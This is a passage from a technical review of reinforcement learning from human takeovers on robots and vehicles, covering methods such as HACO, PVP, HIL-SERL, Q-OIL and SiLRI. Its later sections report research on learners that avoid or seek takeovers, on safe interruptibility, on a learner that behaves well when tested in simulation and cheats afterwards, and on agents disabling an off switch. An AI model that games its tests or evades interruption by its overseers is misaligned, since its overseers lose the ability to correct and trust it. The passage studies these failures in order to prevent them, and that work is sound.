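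In the earlier driving experiment, HACO had about 30 collisions during training, HG-DAgger had 38, and the reward-based learner had about 2,770. HACO's count had a standard deviation of 11 across three runs, and HG-DAgger was run only once, so the difference between the two could easily be chance. Intervention weighted regression (IWR), a third method that learns from takeovers, copies the person but gives corrections extra weight. It had 77 collisions in its single run and a 64% success rate in tests. Having a person at the wheel seems to explain most of the safety during training, while the learning algorithm determined how well the finished policy drove.

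One person took part in each experiment, so the results also depend on how that person drives. Li and colleagues found that HACO's cars drove slowly and yielded often at intersections. They attribute this to the drivers, who usually slowed the car to get it out of danger.

Later attempts to reproduce HACO's results disagree. Huang and colleagues reran it in three runs with one driver and got nearly the same figures as the original, with 30 collisions and 83% success. Their own method, HAIM-DRL, adds a penalty for disturbing the vehicles behind, which is calculated from a traffic model and not from the takeovers. It had 30 collisions and 85% success. All three of HACO's creators later worked on experiments in which participants used a keyboard instead of a steering wheel. In those experiments, HACO had 130 crashes in 40,000 steps and succeeded in only 14% of tests.

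### Frequent short takeovers and rare long ones

Li and colleagues also asked drivers to try taking over rarely, for a long stretch each time, and taking over often but briefly. HACO reached 40% test success with rare, long takeovers and 83% with frequent, short ones. Huang and colleagues tested two takeover strategies and also found frequent signals more effective.

The evidence is limited because both groups ran this kind of comparison only once. Drivers who take over rarely may also wait longer and let more bad actions pass, so the comparison doesn't isolate the length of each takeover. But HACO's design makes the result plausible. The learner receives one takeover cost per takeover, so 1,000 steps of human driving produce ten costs if they are split into ten takeovers and a hundred if they are split into a hundred. After the first few seconds of a long takeover, the car is also back in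 ordinary driving, so the person is demonstrating how to drive in situations their own driving created instead of how to recover from the learner's mistakes.

The human control rate is therefore an incomplete target for saving operator time. The two patterns have the same rate, but the frequent one requires ten times as many decisions to take over and leaves the operator little chance to relax between takeovers. An operator who steps in less often to save effort may need a longer training session to reach the same result. Ending each takeover sooner, once the machine has recovered, may be the most useful way to reduce control time.

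### Proxy Value Propagation

Takeovers become rarer as the learner improves, even if the operator's habits stay the same. HACO stores all its data in one buffer, so the learner's own driving then outnumbers the corrections. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) describe cars that kept forgetting how to pull away from a standstill because the demonstrations lasted only a moment. Their method, PVP, first presented in 2023, keeps the operator's corrections and the learner's driving in separate buffers and draws half of every training batch from each.

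PVP also sets fixed values for the actions in a takeover, +1 for the person's action and −1 for the rejected proposal. Its critic minimises

I·[ (Q(s, a_human) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_learner) + 1)² ] + (Q(s, a) − γ·max Q(s′, a′))²

where a is the executed action and the maximum is over possible next actions a′. In the earlier example, the two takeover terms would be (0.3 − 1)² + (0.4 + 1)² = 2.45. With a step size of 0.1, they would raise the value of the driver's action from 0.3 to 0.44 and lower that of the proposal from 0.4 to 0.12. The pressure disappears once the values reach +1 and −1. HACO's preference term has no such limit and can keep pushing the two apart.

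The last part spreads these values to the steps without a takeover, just as HIL-SERL's critic spreads value backwards from the socket. This lets the learner distinguish between unlabelled actions. When Peng and colleagues removed this part, test success in one driving simulator fell from 86% to 22%.

Using +1 and −1 as ordinary rewards would not work, because a critic update needs the state that followed the action. The rejected action was never executed, so it has no following state, and executing it on a real car to observe one would defeat the purpose of the takeover.

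The keyboard experiments compared PVP with the other methods. The table adds a calculated crash rate. Its first row gives the results for a person driving the whole time.

| Method | Steps under human control | Crashes in training | Crashes per 1,000 steps | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving only | 30,000 (100%) | 39 | 1.3 | 97% |
| IWR | 35,800 (79%) | 52 | 1.2 | 47% |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 (76%) | 56 | 1.1 | 5% |
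| HACO | 19,200 (48%) | 130 | 3.3 | 14% |
| PVP | 14,600 (37%) | 77 | 1.9 | 86% |

PVP produced by far the best policy and needed the least human control, but its crash rate during training was about 70% higher than that of HG-DAgger, whose learner had control for only a quarter of the steps. A person driving the whole time crashed 39 times, so the simulator's heavy traffic and the keyboard probably account for many of the crashes under every method. Only PVP's figures come from repeated runs, and they describe the best version of the policy found during training. An additional run of PVP with the simulator's task reward had 30 crashes, but its test success was lower, at 76%.

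Five students also rated how tiring the methods were to supervise, on a five-point scale where a higher score means less stress. PVP averaged 4.7 and HACO 2.3. Peng and colleagues attribute much of the difference to randomness in the learner's actions. HACO's policy varies its actions to explore, which made the car jitter, while PVP always takes the action it currently estimates to be best. When the researchers added randomness to PVP in another simulator, the number of human-controlled steps rose from 6,600 to 12,300 and test success fell from 73% to 20%. Participants said they struggled to react when the car suddenly turned towards the side of the road. A predictable learner can thus reduce both the time a person spends in control and the strain of watching. PVP still assumes that the person is present and attentive throughout.

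### Training real robots and vehicles

For mobile robots, Peng and colleagues added an imitation term to PVP. The policy in their version, PVP4Real, minimises

−Q(s, a) − I·log π(a_human|s)

The first term favours actions with a high proxy value. The second, which applies only during takeovers, makes the policy more likely to repeat the person's action. Copying the person speeds up learning if the corrections are good, but it reintroduces the dependence on the operator's skill that RLIF is meant to avoid.

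Using colour and depth images, a wheeled delivery robot learned to drive along a corridor about 20 metres long while avoiding obstacles and people. The same robot and a four-legged one also learned to follow a person at a distance of about four metres. Each training session consisted of 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of human supervision, and took less than 15 minutes in all. Both robots learned from scratch, without a reward or practice in simulation.

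In the corridor, the trained robot passed 85% of the stationary obstacles and 90% of the moving people, and it made every emergency stop. A policy that only copied about 2,000 steps of human driving scored 50%, 45% and 60% on the same three tests. Each test had 20 trials, so 85% means the robot failed three times, either by colliding or by getting stuck.

The seven minutes are an upper limit on the person's time in control. Peng and colleagues describe the 2,000 steps as total interaction in one place and as the amount of human demonstration in another, so the human control rate is unclear. For the real robots, they report success rates after training but no count of collisions during it. Their results therefore show that a person can train a small robot quickly through takeovers, but not how safe the training was. Their simulated experiments don't show how safe training is under a human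 overseer either, because a program acted as the overseer.

Training a road vehicle took much longer. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) reports experiments with a related method, H-DSAC, in which the driver took over frequently during the first 10,000 steps. The vehicle then learned to drive straight, although its speed still fluctuated. At around 50,000 steps, the researchers introduced pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, and the takeover rate rose sharply for a time. By 80,000 steps, the vehicle could complete the route on its own. It also handled a second route it had not trained on, including a stationary vehicle in its way.

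The sudden rise shows that a takeover rate that fell under one set of conditions can rise again when those conditions change. The researchers knew when they were adding traffic, so the driver could prepare for more takeovers. On an ordinary road, conditions can change just as much without warning, after the driver has had little to do for a long time.

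## Combining takeovers with a task reward on real robots

When a program can detect success, as in HIL-SERL, a task reward lets the robot keep improving after the operator stops correcting it. Several newer methods build on HIL-SERL to reduce the operator's work or to cope with poor corrections.

### The HIL-SERL recipe

For each new task, Luo and colleagues go through four steps:

1. They choose the cameras. A wrist camera moves with the gripper, which helps the policy work when the socket is in a different place. If it can't show enough of the scene, they add side cameras.
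2. They train the success detector, adding examples of any cases it gets wrong, and record the demonstrations.
3. They start the robot. One program runs the policy and sends the resulting data to a second program, which trains the critic and the policy and regularly sends back an updated policy.
4. The operator takes over often at first, then less as the policy improves.

Luo and colleagues found that the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They warn against repeatedly using long takeovers to guide the robot to success, because the critic then overestimates future reward and training becomes unstable. This probably happens because the buffer fills with successes that the learner could not have achieved alone. Luo and colleagues did use long takeovers at the start, but shortened them as the policy improved.

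### Training times and human control

The table shows six of the tasks. The time the robot spent moving is calculated from the number of training steps, at ten steps a second. The HG-DAgger policies were trained to copy the operator, using the same number of episodes and a similar number of takeovers.

| Task | Training time | Time spent moving | HIL-SERL success | HG-DAgger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
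| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 h | 35 min | 100% | 79% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 53 min | 100% | 29% |
| Inserting a USB plug | 2.5 h | 83 min | 100% | 26% |
| Fitting a car dashboard part (two arms) | 2 h | 60 min | 100% | 41% |
| Passing an object between arms | 2.5 h | 72 min | 100% | 79% |
| Fitting a timing belt (two arms) | 6 h | 180 min | 100% | 2% |

The robot moved for only about half of the training time. Resets, deliberate stops and computation took up the rest, so an operator who stays throughout needs about two hours to collect one hour of data.

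Each success rate comes from 100 trials, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The starting positions varied little, by 2 cm and 10 degrees for the USB plug, and Luo and colleagues did not test the policies in unstructured environments.

In the tasks with corrections, the human control rate eventually fell to 0%, whereas with HG-DAgger it didn't fall consistently. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to the robot practicing how to correct its own errors. In the memory-card task, the positions the robot visited gradually formed a funnel from the various starting points to the slot. Under HG-DAgger, the positions remained more spread out.

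The corrections were essential for some tasks. When Luo and colleagues replaced them with 200 demonstrations, success fell to 48% for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard part, though the robot still flipped an object in a pan every time. Without demonstrations or corrections, it never succeeded at any of the three tasks.

Operators made no corrections during training on two tasks, the pan flip and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. A person could not have corrected a Jenga attempt in time, because it lasts at most two seconds and drivers in partly automated cars took 2.14 seconds on average to respond.

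### A bonus for following corrections

HIL-SERL stores the corrections without training the policy to copy them. Poor corrections therefore do limited harm, but good ones help only after the reward for success has spread back to them. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that operators' corrections were often poor. They designed Q-OIL to use corrections sooner without treating them as expert actions. It gives a small bonus, 0.025 in most of their experiments, for every step under human control.

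The bonus could teach the robot to make mistakes. Suppose a robot holding a peg can approach the hole in two ways, and success is worth 1. A careful approach succeeds without help in 60 steps. A careless one jams the peg after ten steps, the operator takes over for twenty, and the robot succeeds 100 steps after it started. With γ = 0.99, the task reward alone gives these values:

- careful approach: 0.99⁶⁰ = 0.55
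- careless approach: 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37

Now suppose a single critic learns from the reward and the bonus together, and the policy has learned to repeat the operator's corrections. At the start of the takeover, the twenty bonuses are worth

0.025 × (1 − 0.99²⁰)/(1 − 0.99) = 0.46

Ten steps earlier, the bonuses are worth 0.41. The careless approach is now worth 0.37 + 0.41 = 0.78, so the policy will learn to jam the peg. A 200-step episode entirely under human control would earn bonuses worth about 2.2, more than twice the reward for success.

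Q-OIL avoids this by training two critics, with these targets:

- task critic: r + γ·Q_task(s′, a′)
- optimistic critic: r + bonus + γ·Q_task(s′, a′)

The policy chooses actions that the optimistic critic rates highly, but both critics estimate future reward using the task critic, which never receives a bonus. The value of the careless approach therefore stays at 0.37. When the operator takes over 90 steps from success, the task critic's value for the first correction is 0.405 and the optimistic critic's is 0.430. The higher value makes the policy more likely to try the correction, without making the mistake before it more attractive. An imitation term with a weight of 0.1 also pushes the policy towards the operator's actions.

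Experiments on simulated manipulation tasks support the design. Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while a version with one critic got worse as the bonus increased.

Teegavarapu and colleagues expect the bonus to fade on its own because takeover steps make up a shrinking share of the training data, but it may not fade much in a short run. If the operator controls 2,000 of the first 5,000 steps and none of the next 5,000, a fifth of the stored steps still carry the bonus at the end.

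On a real robot arm, Q-OIL learned to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Its success rates were 10–50% higher than those of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. One operator supervised all the runs, which lasted up to 10,000 steps.

HIL-SERL failed to learn within a small number of steps in these experiments. This is consistent with its earlier results, because Luo and colleagues used 18,000 to 108,000 steps for the tasks in which they corrected the robot. The comparison shows that Q-OIL learns faster early in training, which matters for operator time, but it provides little evidence about which method would eventually produce the better policy.

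### When to copy the operator

A method can also copy the operator in some states and rely on the critic in others. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) choose between the two based on how consistently the operator acts. Their operators picked up a decorative Chinese knot in much the same way each time, but their movements varied more where the task required high precision. Zhao and colleagues take such variation as a sign that the operator is unsure.

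Their method, SiLRI, trains a network to predict the operator's average action β(s) in each state and how much the action varies, σ(s). The policy's action π(s) is then chosen to minimise

[ −Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s)·‖π(s) − β(s)‖² ] / (λ(s) + 1)

Only the critic matters when λ is 0, while the imitation term has three-quarters of the weight when λ is 3. Training raises λ in a state if the squared distance between the policy's action and the operator's exceeds 6σ + 0.1, and lowers it otherwise. This threshold is 0.4 when σ is 0.05 and 1.9 when σ is 0.3.

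But an operator can be consistent without being skilled. One who always approaches a drawer from the same bad angle has a low σ, and SiLRI will copy that angle. The method therefore handles hesitation better than habitual mistakes.

The table shows success rates on four tasks, with 15 trials per figure. Figures in brackets are for trials in which the researchers moved the object while the robot was working.

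| Method | Closing a bin | Pushing a T-shaped block | Hanging a knot | Picking up a spoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 93% (7%) | 53% (27%) | 53% (27%) | 87% (27%) |
| HIL-SERL | 93% (33%) | 27% (20%) | 0% (0%) | 47% (27%) |
| SiLRI | 100% (93%) | 67% (47%) | 100% (53%) | 87% (80%) |

HIL-SERL's results here are far below the 100% that Luo and colleagues reported. Zhao and colleagues let objects move by up to 30 cm in each direction, compared with what they describe as less than 10 cm in earlier experiments, and did not restrict the gripper's rotation. Much of HIL-SERL's original success may therefore depend on giving the robot only a small area to explore. HG-DAgger, which copies the operator and has less to explore, also needed no more human control here than the reinforcement learning methods, contrary to what Luo and colleagues found.

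Imitating the operator's corrections helped early in training but could limit the policy later. Without the imitation term, the bin-closing policy took about 13 minutes longer to reach similar performance. With a fixed imitation weight, it learned quickly and then got worse as more poor corrections came in.

Zhao and colleagues also compared a skilled operator, who needed 99 steps on average to push the block into place, with an unskilled one, who needed 125. After 50 to 60 minutes of training, SiLRI's success rate was stable at around 74%. HG-DAgger's averaged 63% at 60 minutes, with a confidence interval that extended down to 40%. There was only one training run per operator, so this is weak evidence about operators in general.

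The operators also used a foot pedal to correct the success detector's mistakes during training, and they followed written rules on when to take over. Zhao and colleagues introduced the rules because taking over at every minor mistake made the policy too dependent on help.

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, use the critic instead of the operator's consistency to decide how much a correction should count. Their policy moves towards the operator's action and away from the rejected one, with a weight β that training pulls towards

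1 / (1 + e^−(Q(s, a_human) − Q(s, a_learner)))

where a_learner is what the current policy would do in that state. If the critic gives the human action a value of 0.8 and the learner's 0.3, the target is 0.62. Once the learner's action is equally good, the target falls to 0.5. If all values stay between 0 and 1, the target can only range from 0.27 to 0.73, so outdated corrections lose influence but never disappear. In states from ordinary robot control, training pushes the weight towards zero.

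Mo and colleagues tested the method on pressing a bell, pushing a ball and moving a sandbag, and report faster learning with much less human effort than earlier methods. The bell task also shows that a reward for success can be too crude, because it recorded only whether the robot had pressed the bell. The robot should press from above, since a sideways collision can tip the bell over. Without learning from the operator's preferences, it often moved sideways near the bell to make contact sooner. The takeovers provided information about how to press the bell safely.

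### The imitation-based alternative

Sirius, a system from 2023, trains a policy without a critic by copying both the operator's corrections and the robot's own actions, with different weights for each. This removes one source of instability, overestimation by the critic, and suits tasks in which success is hard to detect automatically. However, a policy trained by copying has no direct way to find actions better than those in its data.

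Teegavarapu and colleagues compared Q-OIL with Sirius in simulation, using a program as the operator, and Q-OIL learned faster and reached higher success rates. They also varied the quality of the corrections. Imitation methods such as HG-DAgger were competitive when the operator was flawless, and Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest operators. If an expert is available and the task is easy to demonstrate, imitation may therefore be good enough, and it makes training simpler.

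### Takeovers on a humanoid robot

Corrections are especially difficult on a humanoid robot because the operator must control a whole body and two hands. *ROVE* (2026) describes a system in which a supervisor watches for failures and pauses the robot. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset and motion-capture equipment then copies the robot's posture as closely as possible before the supervisor hands over control. Even skilled operators often hesitate or pull the hands back before making progress.

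The system therefore divides each episode with a takeover into three parts: the robot acting alone, the operator adapting to the robot's position, and the recovery. Each step normally costs 1 point, and there is a penalty of 500 points at the end of the adaptation. Suppose the operator takes over at step 200, finishes adapting at step 250 and completes the task at step 400. The total from the start of the takeover is

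−50 − 500 − 149 = −699

From step 251 onwards, it is only −149. The critic therefore assigns a low value to the hesitant movements and a much higher value to the later recovery. RLIF places its penalty just before the takeover, so it would not penalise the hesitation.

The critic also gives more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones. Suppose two attempts from the same state ended with totals of −100 and −500, which average −300. If underestimating the better outcome counts nine times as much as overestimating the worse one, the estimate is −140. This keeps the estimate closer to what a good recovery can achieve, even when another attempt was clumsy. But if the good outcome was lucky, the weighting could also make a dangerous state look safer than it is.

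The robot's policy was a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Over three rounds of data collection and training, its success rate rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at wiping a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. A policy trained with HG-DAgger did worse than one trained only on the original demonstrations. It often moved hesitantly, apparently because it had learned the operators' hesitation along with their corrections.

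### Learning only part of a task

Giving the robot less to learn can reduce the exploration that a person must supervise. Luo and colleagues split the motherboard assembly into four tasks, trained a policy for each and connected them with scripted movements. They took a similar approach to assembling a shelf, with three learned tasks, and the robot completed it in ten out of ten trials, with up to two attempts at each part.

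Splitting a task works only if the parts are reliable. HG-DAgger's three shelf policies individually succeeded 77%, 79% and 35% of the time. If failures were independent and each part had one attempt, all three would succeed only 21% of the time. HG-DAgger completed the shelf in one out of ten trials, even with second attempts allowed. Splitting also shifts some of the human work from supervising to deciding where the parts begin and writing the movements between them.

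Another approach is to start with a policy that can already do most of the task and learn only small adjustments to it, known as residual learning. Teegavarapu and colleagues did this with a two-armed robot. They trained a vision-language-action model on 25 demonstrations per task, froze it, and let reinforcement learning add a correction to each of its commands:

a = a_base + η·a_residual

The scale η limited each joint's adjustment to about 0.02 radians, which moves the gripper of a half-metre arm by about 1 cm. The robot can still make mistakes, but it doesn't have to try large random movements to learn.

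Both methods in the table learned residual corrections. The comparison method, BC+RL, combined imitation with reinforcement learning but had no bonus for takeovers.

| Task and method | Human control rate | Full task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack pocket, BC+RL | 25.2% | 0% |
| Putting a bottle in a backpack pocket, Q-OIL | 18.1% | 50% |
| Pouring coffee beans, BC+RL | 23.8% | 30% |
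| Pouring coffee beans, Q-OIL | 10.7% | 70% |

Takeovers on the bottle task also fell, from 36 to 17. These differences reflect the bonus and the two critics. They don't measure how much effort residual learning saved, because neither method learned the whole task from scratch. The coffee results come from only ten test episodes per method, so 30% and 70% mean three and seven successes. A person also had to reset the bottle and backpack by hand after every attempt.

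### Physical protection and damage

In these experiments, the operator is only one of the safeguards. HIL-SERL's policy sends a target position ten times a second to a low-level controller, which runs 1,000 times a second and moves the arm towards the target as if a spring connected them. Without limits, the spring would push harder the further the target was from the arm. If the stiffness is 2,000 newtons per metre and the policy sets a target 5 cm below a rigid surface, the arm pushes down with

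2,000 × 0.05 = 100 N

which is roughly the weight of 10 kg. Luo and colleagues limit the distance e that the controller uses, so that |e| ≤ Δ. With Δ = 1 cm, the spring force cannot exceed 20 N, however far away the target is. Making the spring softer would also reduce the force, but the arm would become less precise.

The controller also has a damping force, which resists rapid changes. With stiffness k_p, damping k_d and f control cycles per second, the total is at most

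k_p·Δ + 2·k_d·Δ·f

The damping part of this limit is loose because it assumes the distance could swing from one extreme to the other within a thousandth of a second. When the arm pushes steadily against a surface, the spring part matters most.

A force limit doesn't restrict where the arm can go. In their single-arm experiments, Teegavarapu and colleagues also kept all commanded movements inside a safety box and did not let the gripper rotate. A box can keep the arm away from a wall or a camera, but it has to include the task area, so the force limit and the operator have to protect the socket from the plug.

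In the fastest tasks, Jenga and pan flipping, HIL-SERL's policy commanded forces directly instead of target positions, and the operator made no corrections during training. Neither safeguard is therefore available in the same form for these tasks.

The table shows the physical safeguards and the safety evidence for each reinforcement learning system.

| System | Physical safeguards | Evidence about safety |
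|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | Limited contact force in most tasks | No count of collisions or damage; the assembled computer started up |
| Q-OIL | Safety box and no gripper rotation (single arm) | No count of collisions or damage |
| SiLRI | Limits on the gripper's position | Measured success, human control and episode length, not violations |
| OHP-RL | Controller that yields on contact | Example paths showing sideways movement near the bell |
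| ROVE | Filter that prevents sudden joint movements at takeover | Success rates and examples of failure and recovery |

The human control rate can't replace a count of violations. A robot with a force limit can bump into a socket many times without the operator needing to act, and each bump may be harmless or may wear down the pins a little. An operator who knows that the controller will limit the harm from most mistakes can also wait longer before taking over. The rate could therefore fall because the robot has become more skilled or because the operator tolerates more contact. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to record contact forces and damage throughout training, including the steps on which nobody took over.

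## How takeovers change the learner's incentives

The human control rate can also fall because the robot has learned to avoid takeovers rather than to do the task. For example, a robot that stays well away from the socket needs no corrections. Conversely, if a person always rescues the robot and the rescue carries no penalty, training may never discourage the behaviour that made the rescue necessary. The robot then looks competent during training but fails once it works alone.

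### HACO with the wrong takeover cost

HACO produced both errors when Li and colleagues removed its takeover cost in one experiment and replaced it with a constant in another.

| Cost of a takeover | Behaviour of the finished policy | Test success | Collisions per test episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Drove straight towards the edge of the road | 0% | 1.07 |
| Always 1 | Stayed at its starting point | 0% | 0.42 |
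| Higher if car and driver disagree more (standard HACO) | Usually reached its destination | 83% | 0.79 |

The stationary car had the fewest collisions, presumably because only other vehicles could cause them. Collision counts alone would therefore make this policy look the safest, even though it was the least useful.

Li and colleagues attribute the first failure to the critic estimating how well the car and driver do together, rather than how well the car would do alone. Every takeover raises the value of the driver's action, and the critic's ordinary update can pass some of that value back to the actions that led to the takeover. The critic can then give a high value to steering off the road because the driver has always taken over afterward.

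They attribute the second failure to the driver's reaction delay. In the earlier example of a late takeover, the car was already steering back when the driver stepped in, so HACO's standard cost, based on the angle between the two actions, was only 0.04. A constant cost would be 1 for this correct action, the same as for steering off the road. Recovering can then come to look as bad to the learner as making the mistake, and HACO has no reward for progress to discourage standing still.

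The angle between the two actions ignores their size. If the driver brakes fully and the car had proposed braking a tenth as hard, the actions point in the same direction and the cost is zero, even if the car's braking would have been too weak to prevent a collision.

Each altered version had only one training run, which is enough to show that these failures can happen but not how often. Li and colleagues also tried only one constant, and a smaller one might have worked.

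Whether a takeover penalty makes a robot overly cautious also depends on the rest of its reward. Kendall and colleagues rewarded their car for speed, so standing still earned nothing. RLIF uses only the takeover penalty, so a robot that hovers harmlessly gets the highest possible reward unless the operator also takes over when it stalls. Participants in the Q-OIL study did take over when progress was poor, but an operator told to intervene only in danger would not penalize a robot for doing nothing.

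### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked how a machine can learn from experience that includes interruptions without learning to prevent them or seek them. Their example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it indoors, so it gets no reward. These interruptions lower the average reward for the outdoor job to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, even though the person only wanted to keep it dry.

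Deleting the interrupted episodes is not a safe remedy, because this can bias the data too. Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own policy:

π_b(a|s) = θ·I(s)·π_int(a|s) + (1 − θ·I(s))·π(a|s)

Here π is the learner policy and π_int is the policy imposed during an interruption, such as stopping. I(s) indicates whether an interruption is called for in situation s, for example because someone has pressed a stop button, and θ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect. A learner is safely interruptible if its own policy approaches the policy that would be best without interruptions, even as θ rises towards 1.

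Whether this happens depends on the next action in the critic's update. Two standard algorithms use these targets:

- Q-learning: r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), using the best action available in the next state
- Sarsa: r + γ·Q(s′, a′), using the action the machine actually carried out next

For the warehouse robot, Sarsa includes the rainy-day shutdowns in the value of being outside. Q-learning assumes the robot will carry the box, so it still prefers the outdoor job. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa is not. They also proved that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it draws the next action, a′, from the learner's own policy instead of using the executed action. HIL-SERL's critic already does this, but the proofs cover finite tables of values, not neural networks.

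The proofs require the robot to keep trying every action in every state, including actions that the person wants to stop, which is hard to accept on a real machine. Under one of the schedules that Orseau and Armstrong propose, with its constant set to 1, the probability θ that the stop button works is 1 − 1/√n after n visits to a state. The button would fail 10% of the time after 100 visits and still 1% of the time after 10,000. If it always worked, the robot might never experience the forbidden actions, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

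### Algorithms that ignore, avoid or exploit an override

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the theory to other kinds of override. A Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, assumes that the machine carries out whatever action its policy selects. Their modified-action decision process adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the machine executes action a in state s when its policy is π. This function can depend on the whole policy, so it also covers a supervisor who tests the policy in simulation before letting it act.

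They built a small test of that kind. A program chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. It can complete the task properly, for 0 points in simulation or 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw in the scoring for one extra point. If the program would exploit the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts its real attempt and the program loses 3 points. To ensure exploration, the environment reverses the program's choice between simulation and reality 10% of the time. The averages in the table follow from these rules.

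| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, and Sarsa with the learner's own next action | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes properly | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Completes properly | Completes properly | 1.8 |

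Each algorithm behaved consistently across its 100 training runs. Q-learning ignored the supervisor and kept getting caught. Ordinary Sarsa learned to avoid the situation where the supervisor steps in, like the robot that stays in the warehouse. An evolution strategy, which has no critic, varies the whole policy and keeps whatever scores best, so it found a policy that behaves well when tested and cheats afterwards. Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning's failure may be preferable despite its low score, because the supervisor can see from it that the scoring is flawed.

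Sarsa with the learner's own next action ignores overrides just as Q-learning does, even though it is on-policy and Q-learning is off-policy. Whether a method ignores overrides therefore doesn't depend simply on whether it is on-policy or off-policy.

Ignoring overrides has a drawback when damage, rather than a person, changes the learner's actions. In another of their tests, a program can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions become random. The algorithms that left an off switch alone also drank the whisky, while those that avoided the whisky disabled the switch. Recording the intended action instead of the executed one can make Q-learning avoid the whisky, because the algorithm then treats the randomness as part of the environment. Similarly, the log of a robot with a worn gripper should contain the command if the robot has to learn to work around the wear, but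 the executed action if a person replaced the command.

The theory also assumes that the learner cannot tell when an override is coming. *Discovering Agents* (2022) makes this explicit by redrawing the model so that each decision depends on the state but not on the override. On a real robot, this assumption could fail if a camera shows the operator reaching for the controls.

The version of HACO without a takeover cost came to rely on rescue, even though its critic also uses the learner's own next action. The theory assumes that takeovers change only the action, not the reward. In HACO, however, takeovers create the value that the critic learns, so a takeover can become worth seeking. The same could happen with Q-OIL's bonus if a single critic learned from it.

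### Crediting the proposed or the executed action

Consider again a robot inserting a plug, with just two states, left of the socket and over the socket, and γ = 0.9. Over the socket, pushing down succeeds and earns 1. To the left of it, the robot has three options:

- pushing down bends the pins, which costs 1 and ends the attempt
- moving right earns nothing but takes the plug over the socket, so it is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
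- withdrawing ends the attempt with 0

The learner proposes to push, and the operator moves the plug right instead. The program can record the outcome under either the executed action or the proposed one. The table shows the values that result from each choice, assuming the learner sometimes moves right by itself.

| Record | Value of pushing | Value of moving right |
|---|---|---|
| True values without an operator | −1 | 0.9 |
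| Executed action | No new information | 0.9 |
| Proposed action | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Proposed action, with a penalty of 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Executed action, with the rejected proposal labelled −1 | −1 | 0.9 |

Crediting the learner's proposed action makes pushing look as good as moving right, because the operator replaces the push with a move to the right. If the learner's own movements to the right reach the socket only 80% of the time, moving right is worth about 0.88, so the learner prefers pushing. The robot would then bend the pins as soon as the operator left.

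Crediting the executed action gives moving right its correct value but provides no information about pushing. If the network has wrongly carried over a value of 0.95 for pushing from the state over the socket, the learner will keep proposing it. The operator prevents the push every time, so the learner never experiences the bent pin that would correct its estimate.

A takeover penalty helps the robot distinguish pushing from moving right only if the operator responds to them differently. Suppose the robot is to the left of the socket, and a nervous operator lets it withdraw but takes over whenever it proposes to push or move right. With a penalty of 1, pushing and moving right both score 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 if the program assigns the score to the action the robot proposed. Withdrawing scores 0, so the robot learns to withdraw, much like HACO's stationary car.

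Research on automatic safeguards shows the same problem. A shield is a program that replaces unsafe actions before the machine can carry them out. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), a learner that credits its blocked action with the reward for the replacement never has to learn to avoid the blocked action, so the shield must stay on after training. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that, once the shield was removed, policies that had trained behind it without feedback on blocked actions had more safety violations and performed worse than policies that had trained without a shield. Giving the learner a negative update for each blocked action, even though the action was never carried out, improved its performance during training.

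Other results seem to favour crediting the outcome to the action the learner proposed. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) trained one policy to do a task and another, the recovery policy, to steer away from danger. When the recovery policy stepped in, the task policy learned from the action it had proposed, paired with what happened next, while the recovery policy learned from the action executed. When the researchers trained the task policy on the executed actions instead, it rarely succeeded at removing a block from a simulated pile. They argue that a task policy trained this way keeps proposing the same unsafe actions without learning what follows from them. But the recovery policy was active throughout, so the task policy learned to act with rescue available.

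*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of recording interventions on a simulated drone that had to hover in place, using five algorithms with ten runs each. Crediting the action the learner proposed and adding a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. When the safeguard substituted a different safe action, crediting the substitute made performance worse.

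Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to human takeovers. The safeguard picked its replacement at random from the safe actions, whereas a person usually chooses one that helps with the task. The averages also include on-policy algorithms, which are designed to learn from data collected by the current policy, and Krasowski and colleagues found the harm especially clear in one of these. They recommend using the penalty where possible and crediting executed actions only when the algorithm is off-policy. They also warn that a penalty can fail if the learner finds an unintended way to avoid it.

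If an off-policy learner must later work without help, the program should therefore store both the learner's proposed action and the operator's executed action, and mark when each takeover began. The critic should credit the outcome to the executed action and estimate future value from the learner's own next action. The rejected proposal needs a separate negative signal because it was never executed and so has no outcome. HACO and PVP store both actions and give the proposal such a signal.

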